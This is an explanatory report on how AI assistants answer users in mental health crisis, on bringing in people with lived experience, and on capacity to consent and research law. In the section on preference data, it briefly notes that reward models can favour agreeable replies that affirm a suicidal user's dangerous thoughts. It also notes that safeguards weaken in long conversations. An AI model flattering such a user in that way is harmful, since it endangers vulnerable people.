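# Asking people with experience of mental health crisis how AI assistants should treat them

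## Who decides how an assistant answers a person in crisis

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for writing, coding and looking things up, and also to talk about their mental health, sometimes during a crisis. A crisis is a period of acute distress or loss of contact with reality in which a person may come to serious harm. The company that builds an assistant shapes its answers to such users in advance, through written rules and training, and companies have mostly relied on clinicians to tell them what a good answer is. Some researchers, nonprofits and companies have begun to ask people with lived experience as well, meaning people who know a mental health condition or crisis first-hand rather than professionally.

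When a user writes that they are thinking of suicide, the assistant can show a helpline number at once, or it can acknowledge what the user has written and ask about it before giving the number. This decision comes up repeatedly in this work.

Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared AI developers' public policies on users in crisis as of February 2026. Most wanted the assistant to point to crisis services, but they differed on what else it should do. If a message looked high-risk, Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. OpenAI's policy combined the referral with empathic validation and sometimes a grounding exercise, which calms people by turning their attention to their surroundings. Meta supplied a safety classifier with its Llama models and let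 the developers who build on them decide whether to block a reply or show a banner. Anthropic used a classifier that displays a crisis banner. Because a banner can show a crisis line's number while the assistant keeps acknowledging what the person says and asking questions, referring someone need not mean ending the conversation.

All of this is fairly weak escalation, which means moving a user from the assistant to a helpline, emergency service or other human help. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company connected a suicidal user directly to a person, so the user still had to make the call.

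### The case for each reply

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that an assistant should ask users directly how much danger they are in, respond in proportion, and keep up a supportive conversation before and during a referral. They base this approach on community helpers, such as a teacher, religious leader or peer with some training, who notice warning signs, ask about them directly and connect the person to further help. They hold that a bare referral mainly protects the developer from legal and reputational trouble, and that it can hurt the user. For example, a teenager who opens up about distress for the first time and gets a stock message with a phone number may feel rebuffed and not try again.

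The piece is a commentary, though, and the teenager it describes is hypothetical. Several of its authors work or worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention.

People with lived experience told Saltz and Leibowicz that some of them avoid calling helplines because the call might end in an involuntary psychiatric hold. Others fear the police, whom a hotline may send if its staff judge the danger imminent. These users have already considered calling and ruled it out. The primer also cites research on "warm handoffs", in which a care provider personally connects a patient to the next level of care. These worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Human providers made those handoffs, and whether a chatbot can do anything comparable is an open question.

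The first argument for showing a crisis line number at once is that trained humans are more dependable than assistants, which Kaveladze and colleagues themselves want assistants to tell users. Some users will close the window after one reply and never see a number held back until the third. Asking questions first also helps only if the assistant can use the answers well, and even specialists cannot judge suicide risk reliably. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Developers have also found that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer, so each exchange before the referral gives the assistant another chance to go wrong.

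Both sides would eventually refer the person to a crisis line. They disagree about how many people are driven away when the assistant gives the number early, compared with how many it fails to reach by waiting, and Kaveladze and colleagues give no count of either. The balance probably depends on how severe and recent a person's symptoms or risk are, but someone about to attempt suicide and someone who has had passing thoughts of death for years may send much the same first message.

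### How many people this concerns

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of heightened energy, grandiose ideas and little need for sleep).

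OpenAI gave percentages but not the number of people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with that many users, the percentages come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

ChatGPT's weekly users had grown to more than 900 million by February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave no new rate for either group. By early November the count was 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, cited in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The last two rows below apply the October 2025 rates to these counts, on the untested assumption that the rates have not changed.

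| Date of user count | Weekly users | Signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 1.35 million | 630,000 |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.8 million | 840,000 |

The rates are uncertain, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. They are hard to measure mainly because these emergencies are rare. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 were in a psychotic or manic emergency, and that a detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users. Out of every 10,000 users, it would flag about 17, 10 of them by mistake. Rates can also be too low, as with the 0.15%, which covers only explicit indicators and leaves out users who hint. The two groups also overlap, so adding them would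 count some people twice.

I would treat the totals as an order of magnitude, then, which is roughly how others use them.

 

In April 2026, STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* still used the October rates and concluded only that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress were talking to a chatbot each week.

### Whom a developer can ask

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its 2025 changes by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice. Users were involved mainly as a source of data, through real conversations and user research.

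Clinicians have seen many patients and know, as no single patient does, how a crisis tends to develop over weeks and years. But they know most about the people who come to them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Even patients in treatment hold things back. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend before her death. A therapist in that position cannot see the conversation that the developer needs advice about.

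People who have been through a crisis can describe how a reply feels to the person reading it. For example, someone who fears an involuntary hold may see a helpline number as a risk, which a designer who has never had that fear could easily miss. Survivors can also compare what they wanted at the time with what they now think helped. But their memories may have shifted, and people who died cannot be interviewed.

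Asking people during a crisis avoids relying on their memory of it, but the questions may add to their distress, and they may be unable to consent to them. They may also want something then that they would not endorse a month later. Still, a developer that never asks people in crisis relies entirely on recollection and professional judgement. The groups also overlap, since some clinicians have had a crisis themselves and someone who has recovered from one may have another.

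Apart from what they know, people with lived experience have a claim to be heard because a wrong rule harms them. They would have that claim even if clinicians could predict all their answers, but it does not make the answers correct. People with the same diagnosis disagree, and those who volunteer for a study or panel may be unlike those who don't. A reply that feels kind can also do harm. Skilled therapists validate a patient's pain while gently challenging the distorted thinking that comes with it, but a user choosing between two replies may well prefer the one without the challenge.

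### From a person's words to a model's behaviour

A developer that wants to change what the model itself writes can put what people say in two places. One is the model specification, the developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had updated the Model Spec to make explicit, among other things, that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress and should attend to indirect signs of suicide risk. A rule on the running question might require the model to acknowledge what the user has said before giving a helpline number.

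The other place this is decided is training data. Preference data record which of two or more model responses a rater judged better. Developers use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses, and then train the assistant towards responses that score highly. Suppose raters see two replies to the same disclosure, one that opens with a helpline number and one that opens with a question, and mostly choose the one with the question. The reward model will learn to score replies that open with a question higher, and the assistant will produce more of them.

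Anyone can read a published rule and object to it. A preference can capture a judgement that the rater could not have put into words, but it rarely shows the reason for it. If the reply with the question was also shorter and warmer, the reward model may learn to score replies on brevity or warmth rather than on the order. Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable responses, which in a conversation about suicide can mean affirming a dangerous thought.

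Between a person's words and either of these places lie several stages, and the input can get lost at any of them:

1. Someone establishes whom it is acceptable to ask. This involves informed consent, meaning voluntary agreement by a person who is able to give it and knows what taking part involves, and often ethics review, the approval of a study by an independent committee.
2. Researchers or the company ask, by interview, survey or rating exercise, and take care that the session does no harm. They may also draw on an advance statement, instructions that a person wrote when well about how to be treated when ill.
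3. Someone condenses many answers, some of them contradictory, into advice. A research team can do this, or an advisory board, a standing group of people with lived experience that advises a project or company.
4. The developer turns the advice into a rule in the model specification, or into preference data and a reward model, or sets it aside.
5. Someone tests whether the assistant now does what the participants asked for, for instance with simulated users, which are language models that play a person in crisis.

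Outsiders can rarely trace a piece of advice from the person who gave it to its effect on an assistant's answers. In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people to a workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, including AI company staff, clinicians and people with lived experience. Its rules let participants use what they heard but not attribute it without consent. This protects people who speak about their own suicide attempts, but makes it hard to tell later whose advice a company took.

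### Psychosis, depression and eating disorders

The first two stages are harder in some conditions than in others. Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs, emotions, motivation and perception, according to Psychosis Australia, as quoted by the Australian Psychological Society. A person may hear voices or have a delusion, which is a belief that stays fixed despite evidence against it. OpenAI published a sample exchange in which a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the assistant gently replies that no outside force can steal thoughts. A person who cannot doubt the belief might rate that reply as false and prefer one that took the aircraft seriously. After recovering, the same person might reverse that judgement.

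Depression is a lasting low mood or loss of interest, often with poor sleep, exhaustion, guilt and trouble concentrating. Most people with depression can easily understand a question and its facts, but hopelessness can affect how they judge every option. Someone convinced that nothing will help may dismiss both a helpline and a kind question as useless, and may agree to take part in a study because they no longer care what happens to them.

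Eating disorders are persistent disturbances in eating and in thoughts about food, weight or body shape. People with anorexia nervosa dangerously restrict what they eat, and people with bulimia nervosa alternate between binge eating and trying to undo it. Some people, particularly those with anorexia, value the disorder as an achievement or as part of who they are. They may reason clearly about everything else and still want an assistant that helps them keep the disorder, so a researcher who asks what support they would like has to work out how far the answer reflects the illness.

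Whether a person can take part depends on their decision-making capacity, which none of these diagnoses settles. Capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular decision at a given time. A person may have it for one decision and lack it for another, or regain it within days.

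## Capacity to consent in psychosis, depression and eating disorders

In the United States, assessors usually divide capacity into four abilities, following a guide that Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum wrote for clinicians in 1998. Someone deciding whether to join a study must be able to understand what it involves, appreciate that those facts apply to them, reason with the facts to compare taking part with declining, and express a choice. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, point out that people have these abilities in degrees, but the assessor has to decide yes or no.

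A patient can understand information about a study without appreciating how it applies to her, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, she might correctly repeat that the study will not treat anyone, yet feel sure that the researchers chose her because they have found her cure.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 words the abilities differently. A person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Most people in the field treat the two lists as equivalent, according to *Unwell in hospital but not incapable* (Spencer, Gergel and colleagues, 2018).

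The capacity a person needs in order to consent depends on the decision. Agreeing to a blood test requires less than agreeing to experimental brain surgery, so an assessor has to check whether the person can make the specific decision rather than infer it from the diagnosis.

### Interviews that test capacity

Many researchers use the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research, or MacCAT-CR. The assessor explains the actual study to the person, asks questions about it and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* describes a version with thirteen questions on understanding, worth up to 26 points in total. Appreciation is worth up to 6 points and reasoning up to 8.

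The whole interview has 21 questions and takes about 20 minutes, according to *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias*. It has no pass mark, so the assessor uses the scores as a guide. This makes sense because some mistakes matter more than others. A person can still consent if they forget how long a session lasts, but not if they think they aren't allowed to refuse.

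Interviewers need training because they have to score answers during the interview to know what to ask next. Dunn and colleagues (2006) reviewed the available instruments and noted that each research team rewrites the explanation and the acceptable answers for its own study, and that nobody had measured how consistently different teams do this. Two AI companies could therefore both report using the MacCAT-CR but have asked participants quite different things.

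A shorter option is the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC). In *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research*, Jeste and colleagues (2007) tested it on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people. The UBACC has ten questions, also worth up to 2 points each, and usually takes less than five minutes. *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* classes four of the questions as being about understanding, five about appreciation and one about reasoning. For example, the interviewer asks whether people have to be in the study if they don't want to, and what makes them want to consider it.

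Jeste and colleagues meant the UBACC as a screen for people who need a fuller assessment or a better explanation. Researchers also use it to decide who can enrol, with different cut-offs. *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, the protocol for a trial in Botswana, sets the cut-off at 14.5 out of 20. In *SUCCEED Africa*, a study of people with psychosis in four African countries, a score of 11 or below suggests that the person lacks capacity, and researchers must still use judgement when the score is 12 or above. Someone who scored 13 would be below the Botswana cut-off but might be able to enrol in *SUCCEED Africa*.

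### Psychosis

Spencer and colleagues interviewed 84 people with schizophrenia or a related psychosis on psychiatric wards in south London. Three quarters of them were formally detained. The researchers asked about two real decisions: whether to accept admission and treatment, and whether to give samples and medical data to a biobank, a research store that would bring the patients no medical benefit. An assessor guided by MacArthur interviews then judged each person's capacity under the Mental Capacity Act.

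About half (51%) had capacity to decide about the biobank research, and 31% had capacity to decide about their treatment. Nearly a quarter could decide about the biobank but not about treatment, while three people could decide only about treatment. For two of those three, the main reason was thought disorder, a loss of the normal connections between thoughts, which kept them from following the new information about the biobank. They already knew enough about their treatment to make that decision.

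The symptoms associated with a lack of capacity also differed between the decisions. The odds ratios below show how many times higher the odds of lacking capacity were for each step up in a symptom's severity. They come from the just over half of participants who completed all the relevant tests.

| Symptom | Lacking capacity for research | Lacking capacity for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Thought disorder | 5.7 | No clear link |
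| Poor short-term memory for a story | 2.7 | No clear link |
| Delusions | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Lack of insight into being ill | No clear link | 26.3 |
| Hallucinations | No clear link | No clear link |

The estimates are rough because they come from so few people, and the true figure for insight could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 190. The contrast is also weaker in the full sample, where thought disorder was somewhat linked to treatment decisions and insight to research decisions. Still, all four participants with delusional disorder, which involves delusions without much disorganised thinking, could decide about the biobank but not about their treatment.

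The 51% figure doesn't apply directly to a study of chatbot replies. Spencer and colleagues chose the biobank because a person could weigh up joining it without accepting that they were ill, but a study about how assistants should answer people with psychosis may require some insight into being ill. The sample also left out people the researchers could not safely approach, and probably many who lacked the motivation for more than 90 minutes of interviews.

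Other research has also found that disorganised thinking and poor memory matter a great deal. *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized* (Josiassen, Xavier and colleagues, 2025) cites three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as showing that cognitive impairment threatens capacity more than the severity of psychosis does. Severity still matters to some degree, since the sicker patients in the London study did worse on both decisions. The disagreement is partly about labels, because thought disorder is a symptom of psychosis that directly affects cognition.

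A better explanation should help when people have trouble following and remembering new information. Josiassen and colleagues describe a study by William Carpenter and colleagues whose participants, mostly severely ill long-term in-patients, scored poorly as a group on the MacCAT-CR. Some of them still had adequate capacity, and the researchers found that they could improve patients' capacity. Short, structured explanations and simple illustrated guides that people can keep and look at again tend to work better than long explanations.

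Several teams now let people attempt the test more than once. *Feasibility, experiences and outcomes of using DIALOG+ in primary care*, the protocol for a Ugandan study of an approach to improving patients' quality of life, allows up to three attempts at the UBACC. In *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, a randomised trial of a digital tool for people with intellectual disability, anyone who got a question wrong went back to the information and tried again, earning one point instead of two. With repeated attempts, a person may learn the expected answer without understanding it. Asking for the answer in the person's own words, and again the next day, reduces this risk somewhat.

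### Depression

People with depression mostly score well on tests of capacity to consent. In *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* (1999), Appelbaum, Grisso and colleagues gave the MacCAT-CR to 26 women with major depression who were taking part in a psychotherapy study. The women averaged 23.3 out of 26 for understanding, 4.9 out of 6 for appreciation and 6.5 out of 8 for reasoning, according to a review of research on depression and capacity by Hindmarch and colleagues. Almost all did as well when retested eight to ten weeks later. A study of 20 more severely depressed in-patients also found high scores, even for a riskier research project.

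The results were less reassuring for decisions about treatment. In one hospital, assessors who used a structured interview judged that 31% of 67 in-patients with depression lacked capacity. In another study, physicians relying on their own experience judged that only one of 35 patients with depression lacked capacity, although test scores suggested that up to 20% of the same group had some impairment. Estimates of how many people lack capacity evidently depend a good deal on the method of assessment.

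The main dispute is whether hopelessness can destroy appreciation while leaving understanding intact. Several ethicists in the review think it can. Jodi Halpern describes people so certain of a bleak future that no evidence can change their minds, though they may seem to deliberate by listing the options and the odds. On this view, a depressed man who says "it might help other people, but nothing will help me" may be reporting a symptom rather than a judgement about his prospects.

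The test scores only weakly support this. Forty severely depressed patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy mostly scored well on appreciation, although the quarter with psychotic symptoms scored lower. But physicians judged that 22% of a different group referred for the same treatment lacked capacity. Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the tests miss something. The MacArthur concept of appreciation grew out of American court cases about refusing antipsychotic drugs, so it is better suited to detecting delusions than despair.

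Carl Elliott argues that severely depressed people cannot give valid consent to research if they don't care about being harmed, even if they know the risks and accept that the risks apply to them. Hindmarch and colleagues reply that this lack of concern is hard to tell from low self-esteem, which is common and does not take away anyone's right to decide. For a session of rating chatbot replies, where the risk is mainly distress, I think an assessor should ask people why they want to take part and what they would do if it upset them. Someone who answers that it doesn't matter what happens to them needs a longer conversation before signing a consent form.

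### Eating disorders and values that come from the illness

Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, imagine a depressed patient who passes all four tests and refuses treatment, but who doesn't care whether they live or die or what the doctors do. They argue that such a person lacks a fifth ability, the ability to have values and act on them. Anorexia nervosa is a harder case, because people with anorexia may care intensely about something they came to care about through the illness.

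The argument comes largely from interviews by the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues. In an early study, they interviewed ten girls and young women with anorexia, most of whom did well on the MacArthur test for treatment decisions. Some nevertheless said they knew they might die and would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting, according to Grisso and Appelbaum's summary of the findings in *Appreciating Anorexia* (2006).

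Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women with current or recent anorexia for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010). Many thought the illness could make people less able to decide about treatment, because it could become part of who they were, take away their control, change what they valued and distort how they thought about risk. One said that "you do get to the point where you don't know what's right for you". All 29 approved of compulsory treatment to save a life, and many who had resisted it were grateful later.

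From this, Tan and colleagues argue that the four abilities are not enough for capacity. We respect people's decisions because they express what people care about. If an illness has made someone value thinness above staying alive, a decision based on that value may not be the person's own, even if they reason clearly from it. Tan and colleagues call values that come from an illness in this way "pathological values".

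An assessor could use a test of values to overrule anyone whose values seem strange. The Mental Capacity Act forbids treating people as incapable merely because they make an unwise decision, and such a test comes close to doing that. Tarasenko-Struc, in *The Thin End of the Wedge?*, adds that a value can come from an illness and still belong to the person. He describes an invented patient who admired thinness before she became ill. Her illness strengthened that value, and she has since built her life around it. He also points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder may lead someone to prize cleanliness without making them unable to make decisions.

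Harcarik and colleagues try to limit the danger by requiring that the impairment be substantial and that it come from a dysfunction of the brain or mind. A diagnosis of anorexia mostly satisfies the second condition, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the impairment is "substantial", which Harcarik and colleagues leave to the assessor's judgement. I don't think this protects people very well from an assessor who simply disagrees with them.

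Assessors disagree about capacity in anorexia. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, used a case description to survey physicians who treat eating disorders. In Japan, 23% believed that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to decide appropriately, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Physicians who saw impaired capacity put more weight on pathological values. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* relays the criticism that some findings of incapacity are circular, because assessors treat the anorexia as the proof.

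A blanket rule would also exclude many people who can decide. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Isis Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, in which clinicians judged that 46 of the women had full capacity to make treatment decisions.

Nearly all of this debate concerns refusing treatment that could save a person's life. Agreeing to rate chatbot replies is a much smaller decision, and a woman who values her anorexia may be able to make it. Her values may well affect her ratings, but that is a poor reason to say she cannot consent.

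Capacity checks should be stricter when the risks are greater. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2017) covers a trial in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. It recommends the MacCAT-CR followed by a detailed conversation about compulsion, values, identity and hope, with an assessor who is independent of the research team. A rating study could use the independent assessor and a few of the questions.

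### Testing people or supporting them

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states should not take away anyone's right to decide because they fail a test of their mental abilities. It wanted supported decision-making instead, in which other people help a person to reach and communicate a decision but do not make it for them. If nobody can find out what the person wants, the committee said, others should act on their best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Many governments and psychiatrists do not accept the committee's reading of Article 12.

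If a patient cannot say what a study involves, a functional test like the MacCAT-CR shows a gap in understanding. Someone committed to supported decision-making would ask what might help, such as a shorter explanation, a quieter room, a friend sitting in or another try the next day. The two approaches fit together quite well unless the patient still cannot understand the study with that help.

Hindmarch and colleagues argue that support cannot fully replace assessment, because a doctor may be unable to go along with a patient who chooses serious harm. This objection has less force in research. If a patient with a dangerous illness cannot decide about treatment, someone else has to, but nobody has to join a study. Spencer and colleagues note that researchers must always respect a refusal, whether or not the person has capacity. The difficult case is a patient who agrees to take part but doesn't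 understand what they are agreeing to, even with support, and who will go unheard if researchers turn them away. Research law determines whether anyone else may consent for them.

For *Experiences of shared decision making among patients with psychotic disorders in Norway*, Haugom, Stensrud and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people with psychosis about decisions in their own care. Participants generally felt able to take part in decisions even during bad periods, if someone invited them to, and they stressed how much it helped to trust the professional. Four fifths said they had received too little information. But a third thought that professionals should decide if they became too ill to understand the consequences of their actions. That view is closer to a functional test than to the committee's position. The study was small and included only people whom health professionals had judged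 able to consent.

### Asking again when capacity changes

People who lack the capacity to decide about treatment can regain it within weeks. In a study reported by Hindmarch and colleagues, patients with depression were more likely to regain it within a month of admission than those with schizophrenia and related disorders. In anorexia, a person's preferences may swing from day to day. Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) found in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* that inner conflicts left people with unstable preferences and beliefs.

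A signed consent form is therefore weak evidence that a participant can still consent a week later. Renewed consent means asking again, usually at the start of each session and whenever the person's condition has clearly changed. Under the *SUCCEED Africa* protocol, participants who lack capacity when they join can give consent themselves or withdraw from the study if they regain capacity during the four months of follow-up.

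An unstable choice can also be a warning sign. Harcarik and colleagues describe a man with schizophrenia who agreed to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist spoke to him, and refused it whenever a junior colleague came to take him to the operating room. A researcher who asked him only once could have got his consent without noticing that his choice was unstable. Asking twice, on different days and preferably through different people, would have revealed this.

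Renewed consent is harder when the participant has produced data. A person who recovers may want to withdraw ratings they gave while ill, but if a company has already trained a model on those ratings, it cannot easily undo their effect. The simplest precaution is to hold the ratings for an agreed period, ask for consent again once the person is better, and only then pass them on. Whether the person's view after recovery should outrank their earlier one is a separate question, which also arises with advance statements.

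### An example: rating ten chatbot replies on a ward

Suppose a woman has spent eight days in hospital with psychosis and believes that strangers are tracking her through her phone. A researcher wants her to read ten chatbot replies to an invented message from someone who feels suicidal, and rate each one. Some replies open with a helpline number, while others acknowledge the message and ask a question first. The session takes half an hour, and an AI company will use the ratings to train its assistant.

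The assessor explains this in a few short pieces and then asks questions like these, modelled on the MacCAT-CR.

| Ability | Question | A good answer | An answer that needs follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What will you do in the session? | Read ten replies and say how good they are | Talk to the computer about my problems |
| Understanding | What will the company do with your ratings? | Use them to change how its chatbot answers people | Send them to my doctor |
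| Appreciation | Who are these replies meant for? | Someone in a made-up example | Me, because it knows what I did |
| Appreciation | What would happen to you here if you said no? | Nothing would change | They would cancel my leave |
| Reasoning | What might be good or bad for you about taking part? | It could help other people, but some of it might upset me | I have to, because I had a sign |
| Expressing a choice | Would you like to take part? | The same answer at the start and at the end | Yes, then no, then yes |

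If she thinks her ratings will go to her doctor, the assessor can explain again and check whether she still believes it afterwards. Her belief about cancelled leave is more serious. It may be a delusion or a reasonable guess about life on a ward. Of the 29 young women whom Tan and colleagues interviewed, only two had ever been under a formal treatment order, yet 15 described losing their freedom of choice about treatment. Someone outside the treatment team should therefore invite her, and staff who decide about her leave should not know what she answered.

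Her belief about her phone doesn't determine whether she can consent either. If she thinks the replies contain messages meant for her, she doesn't appreciate what she would be agreeing to, and the researcher should wait. She can probably consent if she knows that the person in the example is invented, understands where her ratings will go and gives the same answer the next morning, even if she cannot yet decide about her own medication.

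She might then give low ratings to every reply that opens with a helpline number, because she thinks calling it would let the strangers find her. Her consent would still be valid. The company could also learn from her ratings how someone in her state may react to a number, but not whether leaving it out is safe.

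## Research rules, company studies and crisis conversations used as data

If the woman on the ward could not follow the explanation even with help, someone else might be able to agree to the session for her, depending on the country. In the United States, it also depends on who pays for the study and why, so a university and an AI company could run the same session under quite different rules.

### The Common Rule in the United States

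Federal agencies share a regulation on human research called the Common Rule. It covers research that a federal agency carries out, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

Under the rule, research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator gets information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A study of the chat history of someone who died by suicide therefore has no human subject, unless the chats identify a living person.

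An institutional review board (IRB) has to approve most such research before it can start. The board checks, among other things, that the risks are reasonable and that the researchers will choose participants fairly and obtain consent. The rule lists people with impaired decision-making capacity among those vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, along with children, prisoners and disadvantaged people. Studies that include people from these groups need additional safeguards, which the rule doesn't specify. The federal regulations have detailed sections on children and prisoners but none on adults with a mental illness.

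If a person can't consent to research, a "legally authorized representative" can consent for them. State law determines who that is or, where it doesn't, the hospital or university follows its own policy on who may consent for someone else outside research.

Another clause says that a board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable people must consider including members who are "knowledgeable about and experienced in working with" them. That describes a psychiatric nurse better than a former patient, though a board may appoint both. A further clause says the board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings among a study's risks. For a study of chatbot replies, those effects may be the largest risk. Ratings from a few hundred people could change what an assistant writes to a million suicidal users a week, but the board would mainly weigh whether the session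 upsets those raters.

Surveys and interviews are exempt if the investigator records the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify participants, or if disclosing the answers could not reasonably damage participants' jobs, finances, reputations or legal positions. The exemption doesn't exclude adults in psychiatric hospitals, so an anonymous survey of in-patients about suicide could qualify.

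### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* states ethical principles for medical research. Ethics committees and medical journals rely on it heavily, though it is not itself a law. The association last revised it in October 2024.

The 2024 text says vulnerability can depend on circumstances and change over time, which suits conditions like psychosis that come and go. It also tells researchers to weigh the harm of leaving vulnerable people out against the harm of including them. Research with particularly vulnerable people has to respond to their health needs, and those people must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the research can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would make their disadvantage worse.

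Someone who cannot consent may join a study only if their representative agrees, and researchers must take account of any values and preferences the person has expressed. The study must also be likely to benefit that person or carry no more than minimal risk and burden.

### The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales

Sections 30 to 34 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* cover "intrusive" research with people who lack capacity. Research is intrusive if it would be unlawful without consent when the participant had capacity. The Health Research Authority's guidance *Mental Capacity Act*, updated in May 2026, counts questionnaires, interviews and the use of personal data as intrusive where the law requires consent for them.

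Nobody can consent for another adult under these sections. The researcher instead consults an unpaid carer, or someone else who takes an interest in the person's welfare, about what the person would have wanted. If this consultee thinks the person would have declined, the researcher must leave that person out of the study.

First, though, a recognised ethics committee has to approve the project. Section 31 sets these conditions:

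1. The research is connected with the condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or with its treatment.
2. There are reasonable grounds to believe that a study confined to people with capacity would be less effective.
3. The research could benefit the person without a disproportionate burden, or it aims at knowledge about the causes, treatment or care of the same or a similar condition.
4. If it only offers knowledge, the risk is negligible and the research doesn't significantly interfere with the person's freedom or privacy.

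The session on the ward might well fail the first two conditions. The woman has psychosis, but the invented message comes from someone who is suicidal, so the study is only loosely related to her illness. A study of how assistants should reply to people with delusions would fit better. The second condition is hard to meet in either study, because about half of the psychiatric in-patients in the London study could decide about research for themselves. The company would need to explain what it could learn only from patients who could not.

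Section 33 gives people who do take part some control. The researcher must stop anything a participant appears to object to, unless it protects them from harm or discomfort, and must withdraw them without delay if they show in any way that they want to leave. The researcher must also put participants' interests ahead of those of science and society.

Section 34 is a transitional rule for studies that began before these provisions took effect. In later studies, consent generally lapses when a participant loses capacity. The researcher can then either withdraw the person and destroy or anonymise their data, or get approval under the Act and consult someone about keeping the person in the study.

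### Montenegro's ban

A stricter rule would exclude everyone who cannot consent. *No research for the decisionally-impaired mentally ill* (Dakić, 2020) describes a 2013 Montenegrin law that banned biomedical research with people whose mental illness prevents them from consenting. The country's earlier law had allowed such research under safeguards much like those above, taken from a European protocol. After the ban, other Montenegrin laws still allowed research with people who lacked capacity for other reasons.

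Nobody has explained the change publicly. Dakić, a psychiatrist in Montenegro, reports speculation that legislators worried about exploitation in a poor country with a corrupt health system. A European index ranked that system 34th out of 35 the same year. The worry is reasonable, since a small payment can sway a poor patient or the relative who decides for them.

But the ban also keeps researchers from gathering evidence that would improve these patients' care. They can't study how to treat people in severe psychosis if the only participants are those well enough to consent. Montenegrin courts can also deprive people of legal capacity because of a disability, so the ban may exclude some who could decide for themselves. Dakić doesn't count the studies that Montenegro lost, and the loss is probably hard to measure in a small country that already did little psychiatric research.

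An AI company that excludes everyone with current symptoms from its studies creates a similar gap. The exclusion spares these people an upsetting half-hour in a study, even though the company's assistant still talks to them every day.

### When a company's study falls outside the rules

The table shows how the rules would apply to the same rating session depending on who ran it. The last column assumes the session takes place in England or Wales.

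| Who runs the session, and why | Common Rule | Mental Capacity Act, for a participant who lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers with a federal grant, to publish findings | Applies | Requires approval |
| University researchers with a company's money, to publish findings | Usually doesn't apply, but the university may require review anyway | Requires approval |
| Company staff with the company's money, to publish findings | Doesn't apply | Requires approval |
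| Company staff with the company's money, only to improve the assistant | Doesn't apply | Doesn't require approval if the work isn't research |

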